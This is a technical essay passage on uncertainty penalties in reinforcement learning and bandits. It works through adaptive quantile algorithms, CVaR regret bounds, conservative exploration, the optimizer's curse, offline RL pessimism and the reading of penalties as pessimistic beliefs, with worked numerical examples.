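Song and colleagues consider an agent that follows one fixed policy for $N$ steps. Let $\bar n_s$ be the share of those steps spent in state $s$, so that the agent has about $\bar n_sN$ observations of what the policy's action does there. The earlier formula for the average shift that the $\alpha$ quantile causes in the expected value of the next state then becomes

$$z_\alpha\,e(s),\qquad e(s)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}[V(s')]}{\bar n_s N}}.$$

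$V(s')$ is the true value of the next state under the policy, and its variance measures how much that value varies across transitions. $z_\alpha$ is again the standard normal quantile. The square root is the standard error of an average over $\bar n_sN$ observations. The penalty is therefore a fixed number of standard errors, so it shrinks at the same rate as the estimation error it is meant to cover.

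For the whole value function, the result is

$$V_\alpha\approx V+(I-\gamma P)^{-1}\,\gamma\,e\,(z_\alpha+Z),$$

where $P$ contains the true transition probabilities under the policy and $Z$ is a separate standard normal error for each state. The inverse matrix equals $I+\gamma P+\gamma^2P^2+\dots$, so it adds the shift in the current state to the discounted shifts in all the states the agent can expect to visit later.

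In a simple example, an agent moves between two states, High and Low, which pay 1 and 0 per period. The next state is High with probability 1/2, whichever state the agent is in. With a discount factor of 0.9, High is worth 5.5 and Low 4.5, so the next state's value has a standard deviation of 0.5. After 200 steps the agent has seen about 100 transitions from each state, so the standard error of each one-step estimate is $0.5/\sqrt{100}=0.05$. Using the 10% quantile, for which $z_\alpha=-1.28$, lowers each estimate by 0.064. The same shift recurs at every later step, so the total reduction is $0.9/(1-0.9)=9$ times as large.

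| Steps | One-step shift | Shift in the value of High | Standard deviation of the estimation error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | −0.064 | −0.58 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | −0.020 | −0.18 | 0.10 |
| 20,000 | −0.006 | −0.06 | 0.03 |

A hundred times more data cuts the penalty by a factor of ten, but the agent remains equally pessimistic relative to its own error. At every sample size, a one-step estimate has a 10% chance of being above the truth, while the estimated value of High has only about a 3.6% chance. This chance is lower because the penalties all act in the same direction, whereas the errors in the two states partly cancel.

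The prior's influence also fades, and faster than the penalty's. A Dirichlet prior (the standard prior for a list of probabilities) acts like a fixed number of imaginary observations, so its effect on the estimates shrinks as $1/N$. With plenty of data, most of the remaining distortion comes from the risk level.

### The earlier result for CVaR

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* proves the corresponding result for CVaR, with $-\varphi(z_\alpha)/\alpha$ in place of $z_\alpha$. For the worst 10% of the posterior, this factor is −1.755. In the example, the one-step shift after 200 steps would be −0.088 and the total −0.79. The theorem gives a penalty, but the paper's restatement of it as a formula for the value function has a stray minus sign that turns the penalty into a bonus.

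The two papers make different assumptions about the data. The CVaR theorem needs independent samples of each action in each state, as if someone could put the agent in any state on request. Song and colleagues' later theorem needs only a single path through the environment, in which each state depends on the one before. The CVaR paper's numerical check also used single-path data. It followed one policy through FrozenLake for between 10,000 and a million steps and repeated this 500 times. The errors approached the predicted normal distribution, as Song and colleagues' theorem implies.

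### Penalties that never fade

Both theorems require $\bar n_s > 0$ for every state $s$, so that the agent keeps sampling the policy's action in every state. Song and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and exploration diminishes with more data. That holds for the policy that generated the data. But to choose a policy, the agent also has to score actions that this policy doesn't take, and the count for such an action can stay the same however large $N$ grows.

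Suppose the agent in the Low state has a second action, which it has tried four times. This action leads to next states worth 0.1 more on average, with the same spread. Even if the agent's estimate is exactly right, using the 10% quantile subtracts $1.28\times0.5/\sqrt4=0.32$ from it. Once the penalty on the familiar action has almost gone, the agent would need about 41 trials of the new action to prefer it but, like the agent that used lower bounds, it never tries it that often.

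A shrinking penalty is therefore reassuring only if something else keeps data arriving. That could be an outside source of data, a change in the agent's risk level, an explicit bonus for exploring, or an allowance for losses from trials.

### The adaptive quantile algorithm

Song and colleagues change the risk level. Their algorithm gives every action in every state its own quantile, which can be above 1/2, where the penalty becomes a bonus. The agent makes a series of plans, numbered $k=1,2,\dots$, and for each one it does the following:

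1. It updates the posterior. For each action in each state, it starts with a count of one for every possible next state and adds the transitions it has observed.
2. It computes relative visit counts. Let $N_k^+(s,a)$ be the number of times it has tried action $a$ in state $s$, or 1 if it has never done so. The relative count $r_k(s,a)$ is this number divided by its average over all state-action pairs. A pair with 5 trials when the average is 20 has $r_k=0.25$.
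3. It sets the quantile levels to
$$\alpha_k(s,a)=\max\{1-\delta\,r_k(s,a)\,g_k,\ \underline\alpha\},\qquad g_k=\frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt k}.$$
The floor $\underline\alpha$ is the most cautious level allowed, and $\delta$ controls how strongly the schedule pushes towards it.
4. It solves the Bellman equation with these quantiles, holding the posterior fixed. In practice it draws samples from the posterior and takes the quantile of the samples.
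5. It follows the resulting policy. After each step it continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise makes a new plan, so a plan lasts ten steps on average when $\gamma=0.9$. With this random length, the expected total reward during a plan equals the usual discounted reward.

The factor $g_k$ rises from 0.69 to 1.04 over the first four plans, then falls to 0.53 by plan 100 and 0.24 by plan 1,000. It is meant to make the agent cautious at first and more exploratory later, so the early rise is contrary to its purpose. The relative count raises the quantile for neglected actions, which a fixed quantile does not do.

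### How cautious the schedule is

The agent's early behaviour depends almost entirely on $\delta$. The paper's theory suggests $\delta=1/\sqrt{SA}$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions, if the user doesn't want extra early caution. For RiverSwim with six states and two actions, that is 0.29. The experiment used $\delta=5$ and a floor of 20%. The table compares the two settings, assuming that each plan lasts ten steps and that the agent has tried all pairs but one.

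| Plan | Steps so far | Untried pair, $\delta=0.29$ | Average pair, $\delta=0.29$ | Untried pair, $\delta=5$ | Average pair, $\delta=5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 90 | 96% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| 50 | 490 | 99.5% | 81% | 92% | 20% |
| 200 | 1,990 | 99.9% | 88% | 98.7% | 20% |
| 450 | 4,490 | 99.98% | 91% | 99.6% | 20% |

With $\delta=0.29$ the agent is optimistic from its first step. The level for a pair with an average number of visits never falls below the 70% quantile. In the tenth plan, only the pairs the agent knows best, those with more than about 1.8 times the average number of visits, have a level below the median.

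With $\delta=5$, the agent starts out cautious about untried actions, but only briefly. Their quantile level passes 50% after roughly 110 of the experiment's 4,500 steps. The average pair stays at the floor throughout, because it would leave only after about 2,950 plans and the experiment had about 450. The agent therefore keeps a low quantile for familiar actions, where the posterior is narrow and the penalty small, but soon gives neglected actions a large bonus. This may be why it had lower regret than posterior sampling in RiverSwim, where fixed low quantiles failed.

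Song and colleagues also tested $\delta=5$, 10 and 15 in FrozenLake without the shortcut. Final regret was 297, 291 and 288, and they conclude that the algorithm isn't very sensitive to $\delta$ in this range. All three values are so large that an average pair would stay at the floor for the whole run. A more informative test would include the theoretical value, 0.125 for that problem.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

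For $T$ steps, with $T\ge S^2A$, Song and colleagues prove that Bayesian regret against the true optimum is at most of order

$$\gamma H^2\sqrt{SAT\,\Big(1+\ln\frac{1}{1-\underline\alpha}\Big)}+\delta H^2SA\sqrt T+H^3SA,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. Regret grows at most like $\sqrt T$, so the average loss per step tends to zero. An agent that stayed in the self-confirming trap would have regret proportional to $T$.

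The proof relies on the plan being optimistic, meaning that its value is at least the true optimum in every state. By the definition of a quantile, the true expected value of the next state is at most the agent's $\alpha_k$ quantile with posterior probability at least $\alpha_k$. The relative counts sum to $SA$ over all pairs, so by a union bound the plan is optimistic with probability at least $1-\delta SA\,g_k$. When the plan is optimistic, an action can look best only because it is good or because the agent is unsure of it, and trying it reduces the uncertainty.

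The middle term of the bound comes from early caution. A larger $\delta$ keeps the quantiles low for longer and raises this term in proportion. With $\delta=1/\sqrt{SA}$, the middle term has the same order as the first, and the bound matches the best known rate for posterior sampling, apart from logarithms and the dependence on the horizon. But the table shows that an agent with this $\delta$ isn't cautious early on.

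The bound gives almost no information at the experimental setting. With $\delta=5$ and 12 pairs, the guaranteed probability of optimism is zero until the agent has made more than 700,000 plans, which takes about seven million steps. Over the experiment's 4,500 steps, regret can't exceed 45,000, but the bound's middle term alone is about 400,000 before constants and logarithms. The evidence that the algorithm does well in this experiment therefore comes from simulation, and the theorem adds only that the agent would eventually learn.

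A further bound compares the agent with a robust optimum, the best policy according to the floor quantile under the current posterior. It measures how much the agent gives up, by that cautious standard, when it explores. The order is

$$\gamma H^2\sqrt{SAT\,\ln\frac{1}{\min\{\underline\alpha,\,1-\underline\alpha\}}}+H^3SA,$$

with no $\delta$ term. It is useful only alongside the bound against the true optimum. An agent that always planned with the floor quantile would have no robust regret at all, even if it stayed in the trap forever, because its own choice defines the benchmark.

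Both bounds concern averages over the prior and over chance, so they don't rule out rare disasters. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, study the average regret in the worst fraction of cases. They point out that two algorithms can have similar expected regret and behave very differently in rare, high-regret cases. For example, if one algorithm has a regret of 1,000 with probability 1% and zero otherwise, and another always has a regret of 10, both have an expected regret of 10, but their averages over the worst 1% of cases are 1,000 and 10. Someone who adds a penalty to avoid large early losses would want a guarantee about the worst cases.

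### Keeping the penalty and adding a bonus

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* keeps a fixed CVaR objective and gets its exploration from a separate source, which in the bandit version is random sampling. Ordinary posterior sampling draws one value for each action, but the risk-averse version draws about $1/\alpha$ values and uses the lowest or second lowest as a rough estimate of the action's CVaR.

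Lucky draws can still make an uncertain action look good, but this becomes rare as caution increases. Suppose the belief about a new action's value is $N(0,1)$ and a safe action is worth 0. Posterior sampling tries the new action half the time. If the action is instead scored by the worst 20% of five draws, which is the lowest draw, it is tried only when all five are positive, and this happens 3% of the time. With the worst 10% of ten draws, all ten must be positive, which happens 0.1% of the time.

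The regret bound worsens in the same way. It grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, but one of its constants is $(4\sqrt\pi e)^{(1+\alpha)/\alpha}$, which is about 370 for ordinary posterior sampling ($\alpha=1$) and about $10^{14}$ for the worst 10%. The bound also applies only to a variant that samples from a widened posterior, and this variant did much worse than the plain one in the paper's simulations.

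Those simulations had ten actions and 200,000 rounds. Agents that used the worst 50% and the worst 20% had lower regret than posterior sampling. The agent that used the worst 10% had the lowest regret up to about round 50,000 and the highest by the end. This is direct evidence that the best risk level changes during learning, although the comparison again has no risk-neutral Bayesian policy. The best level also depended on the stakes. In FrozenLake, a less cautious level was best when the agent could climb out of a hole more easily.

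For Markov decision processes, sampling alone wasn't enough to prove a regret bound, because the paper could not establish how much the nested CVaR agent explores. Its solution is to add a bonus to the score of an action that the agent has tried $n$ times:

$$\frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{S^2}{2(n+1)}\ln\frac{4(m+1)S^2AT}{p}},$$

where $m$ is the number of posterior samples and $p$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. Every score starts at $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible value, and can only go down. The resulting regret bound is of order $\sqrt T$ apart from logarithms.

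Song and colleagues object that such bonuses are largest when the agent has the least data, which is when caution matters most. A calculation for a problem the size of 6-state RiverSwim supports this objection. With 4,500 steps, ten samples and $p=5\%$, the bonus is about $505/\sqrt{n+1}$, which exceeds the highest possible value, 10, until the agent has tried an action in a state about 2,550 times. Until then, the action's score stays at 10 and the CVaR term has no effect on it. A much smaller bonus might allow some caution, but the proof wouldn't cover it.

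The bonus and the adaptive quantile have the same difficulty. Both regret guarantees rely on optimism, and they are strong only for settings where the agent is hardly cautious at the start.

### Capping losses against a baseline

Another approach leaves uncertainty as a reason to explore and limits how much the agent may lose in total. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. If the familiar action earns $\mu_0$ on average and the company accepts losing a fraction $\kappa$, the constraint is

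$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu_{a_i}\ge(1-\kappa)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every }t,$$

where $\mu_{a_i}$ is the true mean reward of the action taken in period $i$. The difference between the two sides is a budget. Each use of the familiar action adds $\kappa\mu_0$ to it, and a bad trial reduces it.

The Conservative UCB algorithm first finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound, as an ordinary exploring agent would. It then calculates the lowest the budget could plausibly be after that action, using the familiar action's known mean and lower confidence bounds for all other actions. If the result is at least zero, it takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the familiar one.

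With $\mu_0=0.5$ and $\kappa=10\%$, each familiar period adds 0.05 to the budget. Trying a new action that might be worth 0 can use up 0.45, so the agent can try it once after nine familiar periods, and at first it explores a tenth of the time. If the results are good, the new action's lower bound rises, and the agent revalues all its past trials of that action at the higher figure. Once the bound reaches 0.45, further trials no longer use up the budget.

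An agent that ranks actions by their lower bounds would never make the first trial. Conservative UCB applies the same kind of bound to the running total of rewards rather than to the choice between actions. The possible loss from one trial is small compared with a long record of safe rewards, so the agent can always accumulate enough of them to allow the trial.

Wu and colleagues compare Conservative UCB with the obvious alternative, which takes the familiar action until the budget can cover all the losses of an ordinary learning algorithm and then runs that algorithm. Waiting that long can multiply worst-case regret by about $1/(\kappa\mu_0)$, or 20 in this example, while Conservative UCB only adds a separate term to its regret bound. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid such a term, even if the constraint has to hold only at the end.

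Without a constraint, early losses can be large. In the simulations of *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), ordinary UCB explored heavily at the start and went well over the limit. Algorithms that had to respect the limit in every period never broke it, but incurred some extra regret.

The constraint is harder to apply when actions change the state. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that an action can look safe for one step but lead to a state from which the agent can't recover. Returning to the baseline policy may not rebuild the budget either, because the agent may now be in a worse state than the baseline would have reached. The constraint also can't apply to the rewards the agent actually receives, since even the optimal policy can yield low rewards by chance. Garcelon and colleagues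 instead compare the expected rewards of the policies the agent has followed so far with those of the baseline over the same period.

Their algorithm, CUCRL2, computes an optimistic policy for each episode, evaluates it pessimistically, and follows it only if the constraint would still hold with high probability. Otherwise it follows the baseline for that episode and still learns from the data. Its regret grows as $\sqrt T$. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) looks for a version that doesn't need a model of the environment. With a cumulative limit, an agent that has done well in earlier episodes can still do very badly in one. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) rules this out by applying the limit to every episode.

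Song and colleagues classify this work as safe exploration, in which the danger comes from the environment rather than the agent's ignorance. That classification doesn't fit the bandit constraint well. An agent that knew every $\mu$ would always take the best action and could never break the constraint, so the constraint, like an uncertainty penalty, affects behaviour only while the agent is ignorant.

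The approach needs a baseline known to be acceptable and losses that stop when the agent stops exploring. Both conditions hold in the self-confirming trap. Probing causes a single loss of 0.3, which a 10% allowance covers after nine safe periods. In the irreversible gamble, the bad outcome loses 1 per period forever and would exhaust any budget, so an agent that must stay within its budget at all times can't gamble until it has ruled out the bad environment. The safe action reveals nothing, so the agent can never rule it out without outside data.

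## Acting on a fixed body of data

Sometimes an agent has to choose its policy from past data, with no chance to experiment first or revise the policy later. A penalty on uncertainty then can't discourage useful exploration, because no choice produces data that the agent could use. In the running example with ten periods, the new action is worth 4.76 to an agent that can drop it after one trial, but only $10\times0.2=2$ to an agent that must commit to it for all ten. The difference of 2.76 is the value of information. Commitment also increases the loss from a bad action, from 1.5 to 15 if $\mu=-1.5$.

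With a correct prior, a penalty still can't raise expected reward. The reason to use one here is that estimates from a fixed data set are often too high for the actions that look best.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three options are all worth 0, and an analyst has an unbiased estimate of each with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours options with positive errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

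The effect is smaller when the options really differ. The table shows what happens when the three true values lie a distance $\Delta$ apart:

| $\Delta$ | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which had given a disappointment of only 0.22 at $\Delta=1$.

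Disappointment doesn't always mean a bad choice, since every choice in the first row is equally good. Subtracting the same penalty from equally uncertain estimates doesn't change their order, so a penalty affects the choice only when some estimates are more uncertain than others.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to put a prior on the true values and rank the options by their posterior means. Let $D$ be the data, $i(D)$ the option that the analyst picks after seeing them, and $m_i(D)$ the posterior mean of option $i$. If the prior is correct, then

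$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{i(D)}\mid D\big]=m_{i(D)}(D),$$

because the data already determine which option the analyst picks. Averaging over $D$ shows that the expected disappointment is zero for any way of picking. For example, if the three true values are independent draws from $N(0,1)$, the highest raw estimate averages 1.20 and the option behind it is worth only 0.60. Bayesian shrinkage halves every estimate, which gives the right figure.

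This holds on average over the prior, so an analyst can still be disappointed in a particular case. If all three options are worth 0, for example, the highest shrunken estimate averages 0.42.

### A penalty as a substitute for shrinkage

Suppose the agent must commit to one of eleven actions. One is familiar, and the agent knows it is worth 1. The other ten are new, and their true values are draws from $N(0,1)$. The data contain one trial of each new action, with noise of variance 1.

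| Score for the new actions | How often the agent picks a new action | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw estimate | 94% | 1.13 |
| Raw estimate minus 1 standard error | 56% | 1.21 |
| Raw estimate minus 2 standard errors | 16% | 1.12 |
| Correct posterior mean | 56% | 1.21 |
| Correct posterior mean minus 1 posterior standard deviation | 8% | 1.07 |

An agent that uses raw estimates expects an average reward of 2.19 but gets 1.13. Subtracting one standard error from each estimate raises its reward by 0.08, but applying the same kind of penalty to correctly shrunk estimates lowers reward by 0.14.

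The second and fourth rows match because of the numbers in this example. The correct posterior mean is half the raw estimate, so a new action has to return more than 2 to beat the familiar one. A penalty of one standard error sets the same threshold. If the familiar action were worth 3, the threshold should be 6, which would need a penalty of three standard errors. If it were worth −1, the threshold should be −2, which would need a bonus. Shrinkage lowers estimates above the prior mean and raises those below it, whereas a penalty always lowers them.

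An analyst who doesn't know the prior can often estimate it from the options themselves. Here the ten raw estimates would have a variance of about 2, and subtracting the noise variance of 1 leaves a variance of about 1 for the true values. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and another from the following year both used this hierarchical approach. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) adjust the amount of shrinkage separately for each experiment, so the results depend less on the choice of prior. In simulations and on data from Meta, their method reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. Better shrinkage is an alternative to a penalty when the prior is in doubt.

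### The argument for pessimism

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy for a multi-step problem from a fixed data set. The optimizer's curse is worse there because the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value in every state, and an overestimate in one state raises the estimates for all the states that lead to it.

Most methods use some form of pessimism. As Ni and colleagues explain, many treat an action missing from the data as if it gave the lowest possible reward. Others learn several models of the environment and subtract a penalty where the models disagree.

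The main theoretical argument for a penalty compares the errors that can affect the choice. Let $q(a)$ be the true value of action $a$ and $\hat q(a)$ its estimate, with an error of at most $e(a)$. Write $a^*$ for the best action. An agent that picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat q(a)-e(a)$ is sure that

$$q(\hat a)\ge\hat q(\hat a)-e(\hat a)\ge\hat q(a^*)-e(a^*)\ge q(a^*)-2e(a^*).$$

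An agent that picks the action with the highest $\hat q(a)-e(a)$ loses at most $2e(a^*)$, which depends only on how well the data cover the best action, $a^*$. For an agent that picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat q(a)$, the same reasoning gives a bound of $e(a^*)+e(\hat a)$, so it can do badly by choosing a poorly covered action whose value is overestimated.

Suppose the possible error is 0.1 for a well-covered action and 1 for a badly covered one. Without the penalty, the bound is 1.1 whichever action is best. With the penalty, it is 0.2 if the well-covered action is best and 2 if the badly covered one is. The penalty therefore gives the better guarantee only if good actions were already taken often enough in the data.

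Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reach a compatible result for bandits with fixed data. They consider scores that add a multiple of the uncertainty, subtract one, or do neither, and prove that all of them are minimax optimal, meaning that their worst-case guarantees differ only by constant factors. To justify pessimism, they have to change the criterion to account for how hard it is to predict the value of the best action.

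### Two rules on the same posterior

In *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, Guo (2026) tested a penalty by applying two rules to the same posterior. The simulated problem has four actions, and its states are points in a square. The agent estimates the Q-value of each action in each state, which is the expected discounted reward from taking that action there and acting optimally afterwards. A Gaussian process, which is a prior over functions, gives each Q-value a posterior mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The method also uses data from related tasks when they seem to help.

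One policy takes the action with the highest $\mu-0.75\sigma$ and the other takes the action with the highest $\mu$. The policy that produced the past data took the fourth action only 3% of the time. Guo ran 30 simulations at each of five sample sizes and scored the policies by the average true Q-value of the actions they chose in 1,600 test states.

| Steps of data | Gain from the penalty | Standard error | Fourth action, without penalty | Fourth action, with penalty |
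| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.053 | 0.010 | 49% | 23% |
| 50 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 43% | 23% |
| 80 | 0.034 | 0.009 | 29% | 13% |
| 120 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 12% | 3% |
| 170 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 2% | 0.1% |

With 30 steps of data, the policy without a penalty falls 0.118 short of the best possible score, and the penalty removes almost half of that gap. With 170 steps, the data include about five examples of the fourth action, plus some from related tasks. The agent then rarely picks that action with or without the penalty, so the penalty makes little difference.

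Avoiding the fourth action seems to account for nearly all of the gain. The gain divided by the drop in how often the agent picks that action is between 0.20 and 0.22 at every sample size. In Guo's design, the four actions have baseline values of −0.22, −0.25, −0.28 and −0.45, so the fourth is worth 0.20 less than the average of the other three. If it had been worth 0.20 more, the same change in choices at 30 steps would have produced a loss of about 0.05.

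The prior helps explain why the agent picks such a poor action. It gives every Q-value a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so an action with no relevant data keeps an estimate near 0, above the baseline values of all four actions. The penalty lowers that action's score to −0.375. A familiar action with an estimate of −0.22 scores higher only if its own standard deviation is below about 0.21, which may be why the penalised agent still picks the fourth action 23% of the time at the smallest sample size. With a prior mean of −0.30, the average of the four baselines, an untried action would usually look worse than the best familiar one even without a penalty. Guo's comparison doesn't include an agent with this prior, so it can't show whether a penalty would help an agent with a better prior.

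The way Guo fitted the posterior may also favour the penalty. Both policies use a posterior trained with estimates of future value that already included the penalty. This tends to lower the estimates for familiar actions while leaving those for untried ones near 0, which would give the fourth action an even greater advantage under the policy without a penalty. Guo's other experiment uses data from people choosing between cards, but every method in it includes the penalty.

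### Learning after deployment

Ni and colleagues question whether learning from a fixed data set requires pessimism, and use the risk-neutral Bayesian objective instead. The data set stays fixed, but the agent can learn from its own experience during deployment.

In a two-action problem, the data cover only one action, which succeeds half the time, and the agent has 100 steps after deployment. The Bayesian agent briefly tries the other action and then keeps whichever is better. It earns slightly less than an agent heavily penalised for uncertainty if the other action is worse, and much more if that action is clearly better.

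Exact Bayesian planning isn't feasible for simulated robots, so the paper's algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 neural-network models on the data and treats them as an approximate posterior. For each imagined sequence of steps, it draws one model and uses it throughout, so that a policy with memory can learn to adapt to the environment it is in.

Without a penalty, NEUBAY needs another defence against overestimation. The estimated value of an action is the sum of $H$ imagined rewards and a learned estimate of everything after them:

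$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_{j+1}+\gamma^H\hat Q_H.$$

The policy favours actions for which $\hat Q_H$ is too high, like the analyst who picks the highest estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, 95% of an error in $\hat Q_H$ remains after 5 imagined steps but only 8% after 256. NEUBAY therefore imagines long sequences, typically 64 to 512 steps. It uses posterior uncertainty to decide when to stop a sequence early, which it does only if the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. When Ni and colleagues lowered this limit to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, the average score on 12 locomotion data sets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

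### Where conservative methods did better

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 data sets in four groups. The scores are on a scale where 100 roughly matches an expert:

| Group | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best conservative baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

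The baselines in the last two rows are the best model-based ones. A conservative method had the highest average in every group, although NEUBAY set new records on 7 individual data sets.

NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality data sets and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. This pattern roughly fits the argument for pessimism, which is strongest when the data contain good actions and little else. Ni and colleagues suggest that limits in their approximate posterior may also explain the weak results on narrow data.

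Comparing whole algorithms doesn't isolate the penalty, so they also added one to NEUBAY. It subtracts $\lambda$ times the disagreement between the models from each imagined reward, after dividing the disagreement by its average in the data:

| Group | $\lambda=0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
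| Adroit (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The last two rows leave out tasks with zero scores. A penalty barely helped any group on average, but it greatly changed the scores on some data sets. For example, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one where a one-legged robot learns to hop from medium-quality data. In AntMaze, a conservative method scored highest, but the penalty ruined NEUBAY's performance, so the conservative method's advantage must have come from something other than this kind of penalty.

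The test favours $\lambda=0$ somewhat, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings without a penalty. They also tuned NEUBAY by its performance in the true environment, which is common for these benchmarks but impossible for someone who has only a fixed data set.

### Fixed and adaptive policies

Guo's test and the work of Ni and colleagues both start from a fixed data set. Guo scores each choice separately, so picking an unfamiliar action has no later benefit. In Ni and colleagues' robot tasks, however, an episode can last 1,000 steps, and the agent can use its early observations to act better later.

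Ni and colleagues measured how much adapting after deployment matters by removing the policy's memory, so that it could react only to the current state. The average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 in D4RL locomotion, from 42.2 to 36.4 in Adroit and from 43.2 to 1.3 in AntMaze. It rose slightly in NeoRL locomotion, from 64.7 to 66.8.

Even with the same posterior, a penalty that does no harm to a fixed policy can greatly reduce the expected reward of an adaptive one. Suppose ten periods remain and the new action from earlier has $\mu\sim N(-0.2,1)$. An agent that must commit to one action should choose the safe one anyway, so a penalty makes no difference. An agent that can switch after one revealing trial expects to earn $-0.2+9\times0.307=2.56$ by trying the new action, and it forgoes all of that if a penalty deters it from trying. Ni and colleagues recommend their approach for settings that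 allow such adaptation, and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

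## Whether the penalty is a preference or a belief, and whether it is rational

A penalised agent and a risk-neutral agent with a more pessimistic belief can make the same choices. In the last section, for example, subtracting one standard error from each raw estimate worked as well as using the correct prior. Someone who sees only the cautious choice can't tell whether the agent dislikes uncertainty or expects bad results. The difference matters when judging whether the penalty is rational, because evidence can show that a belief is wrong, but a dislike of uncertainty may persist whatever the evidence.

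### Penalties as gloomier beliefs

The adversary in the game of Rigter and colleagues can also be read as a gloomier belief. For an unknown mean reward $\mu$ with posterior $b$, the formula behind it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu)=\min_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}_b[\xi(\mu)\,\mu],\qquad 0\le\xi(\mu)\le\frac1\alpha,\quad \mathbb{E}_b[\xi(\mu)]=1.$$

The function $\xi$ reweights the posterior towards models in which the action is bad. For the new action with $\mu\sim N(0.2,1)$ and $\alpha=5\%$, the minimising $\xi$ gives values of $\mu$ below −1.45 twenty times their original weight and all other values zero weight. The average of $\mu$ is then −1.86, which is the CVaR score. The penalised agent values the action exactly as a risk-neutral agent would if it were sure that $\mu$ was in the worst 5% of the original posterior.

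The exponential score distorts the posterior more gently:

$$-\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_b[e^{-\lambda\mu}]=\min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[\mu]+\frac1\lambda\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,b)\Big\}.$$

Here $q$ is any alternative belief, and the relative entropy $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,b)$ measures how far it is from the posterior. The minimising $q$ is proportional to $b(\mu)\,e^{-\lambda\mu}$. If $b$ is $N(m,s^2)$, completing the square shows that $q$ is $N(m-\lambda s^2,\,s^2)$, and the relative entropy comes to $\lambda^2s^2/2$. The score is therefore

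$$(m-\lambda s^2)+\frac{\lambda s^2}{2}=m-\frac{\lambda s^2}{2}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the belief about the new action shifts from $N(0.2,1)$ to $N(-0.8,1)$. The expected reward under the shifted belief is −0.8, and the entropy term adds 0.5, giving a score of −0.3. *A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions* (2025) describes the same evaluation as effectively an exponential transformation of utility, so economists can read the formula as either a taste or a belief.

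Some penalties cannot be interpreted as beliefs. If an action's mean reward is 0 with probability 90% and 10 with probability 10%, subtracting one standard deviation from its expected reward gives a score of −2. No belief about those two values can give an expected reward below 0.

The same ambiguity arises in finance. QuantEcon's lecture *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* describes a random shock $\varepsilon\sim N(0,1)$ and a factor $e^{-b\varepsilon-b^2/2}$ that shifts its mean to $-b$, where $b$ is now a number. Asset prices can contain this factor because investors are risk-averse, because their beliefs are too pessimistic, or because they fear that their model is wrong. With $\mu=m+s\varepsilon$ and $b=\lambda s$, this factor produces the tilt from $N(m,s^2)$ to $N(m-\lambda s^2,s^2)$.

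*Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty* (2010) applies such a distortion to a consumer who uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of several models of the economy. The consumer doubts the models and slants the probabilities pessimistically, towards a model in which consumption growth has long-lasting risks. Because new signals keep changing the posterior, the compensation the consumer requires for bearing risk depends on the history of the economy.

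### A different belief for each action

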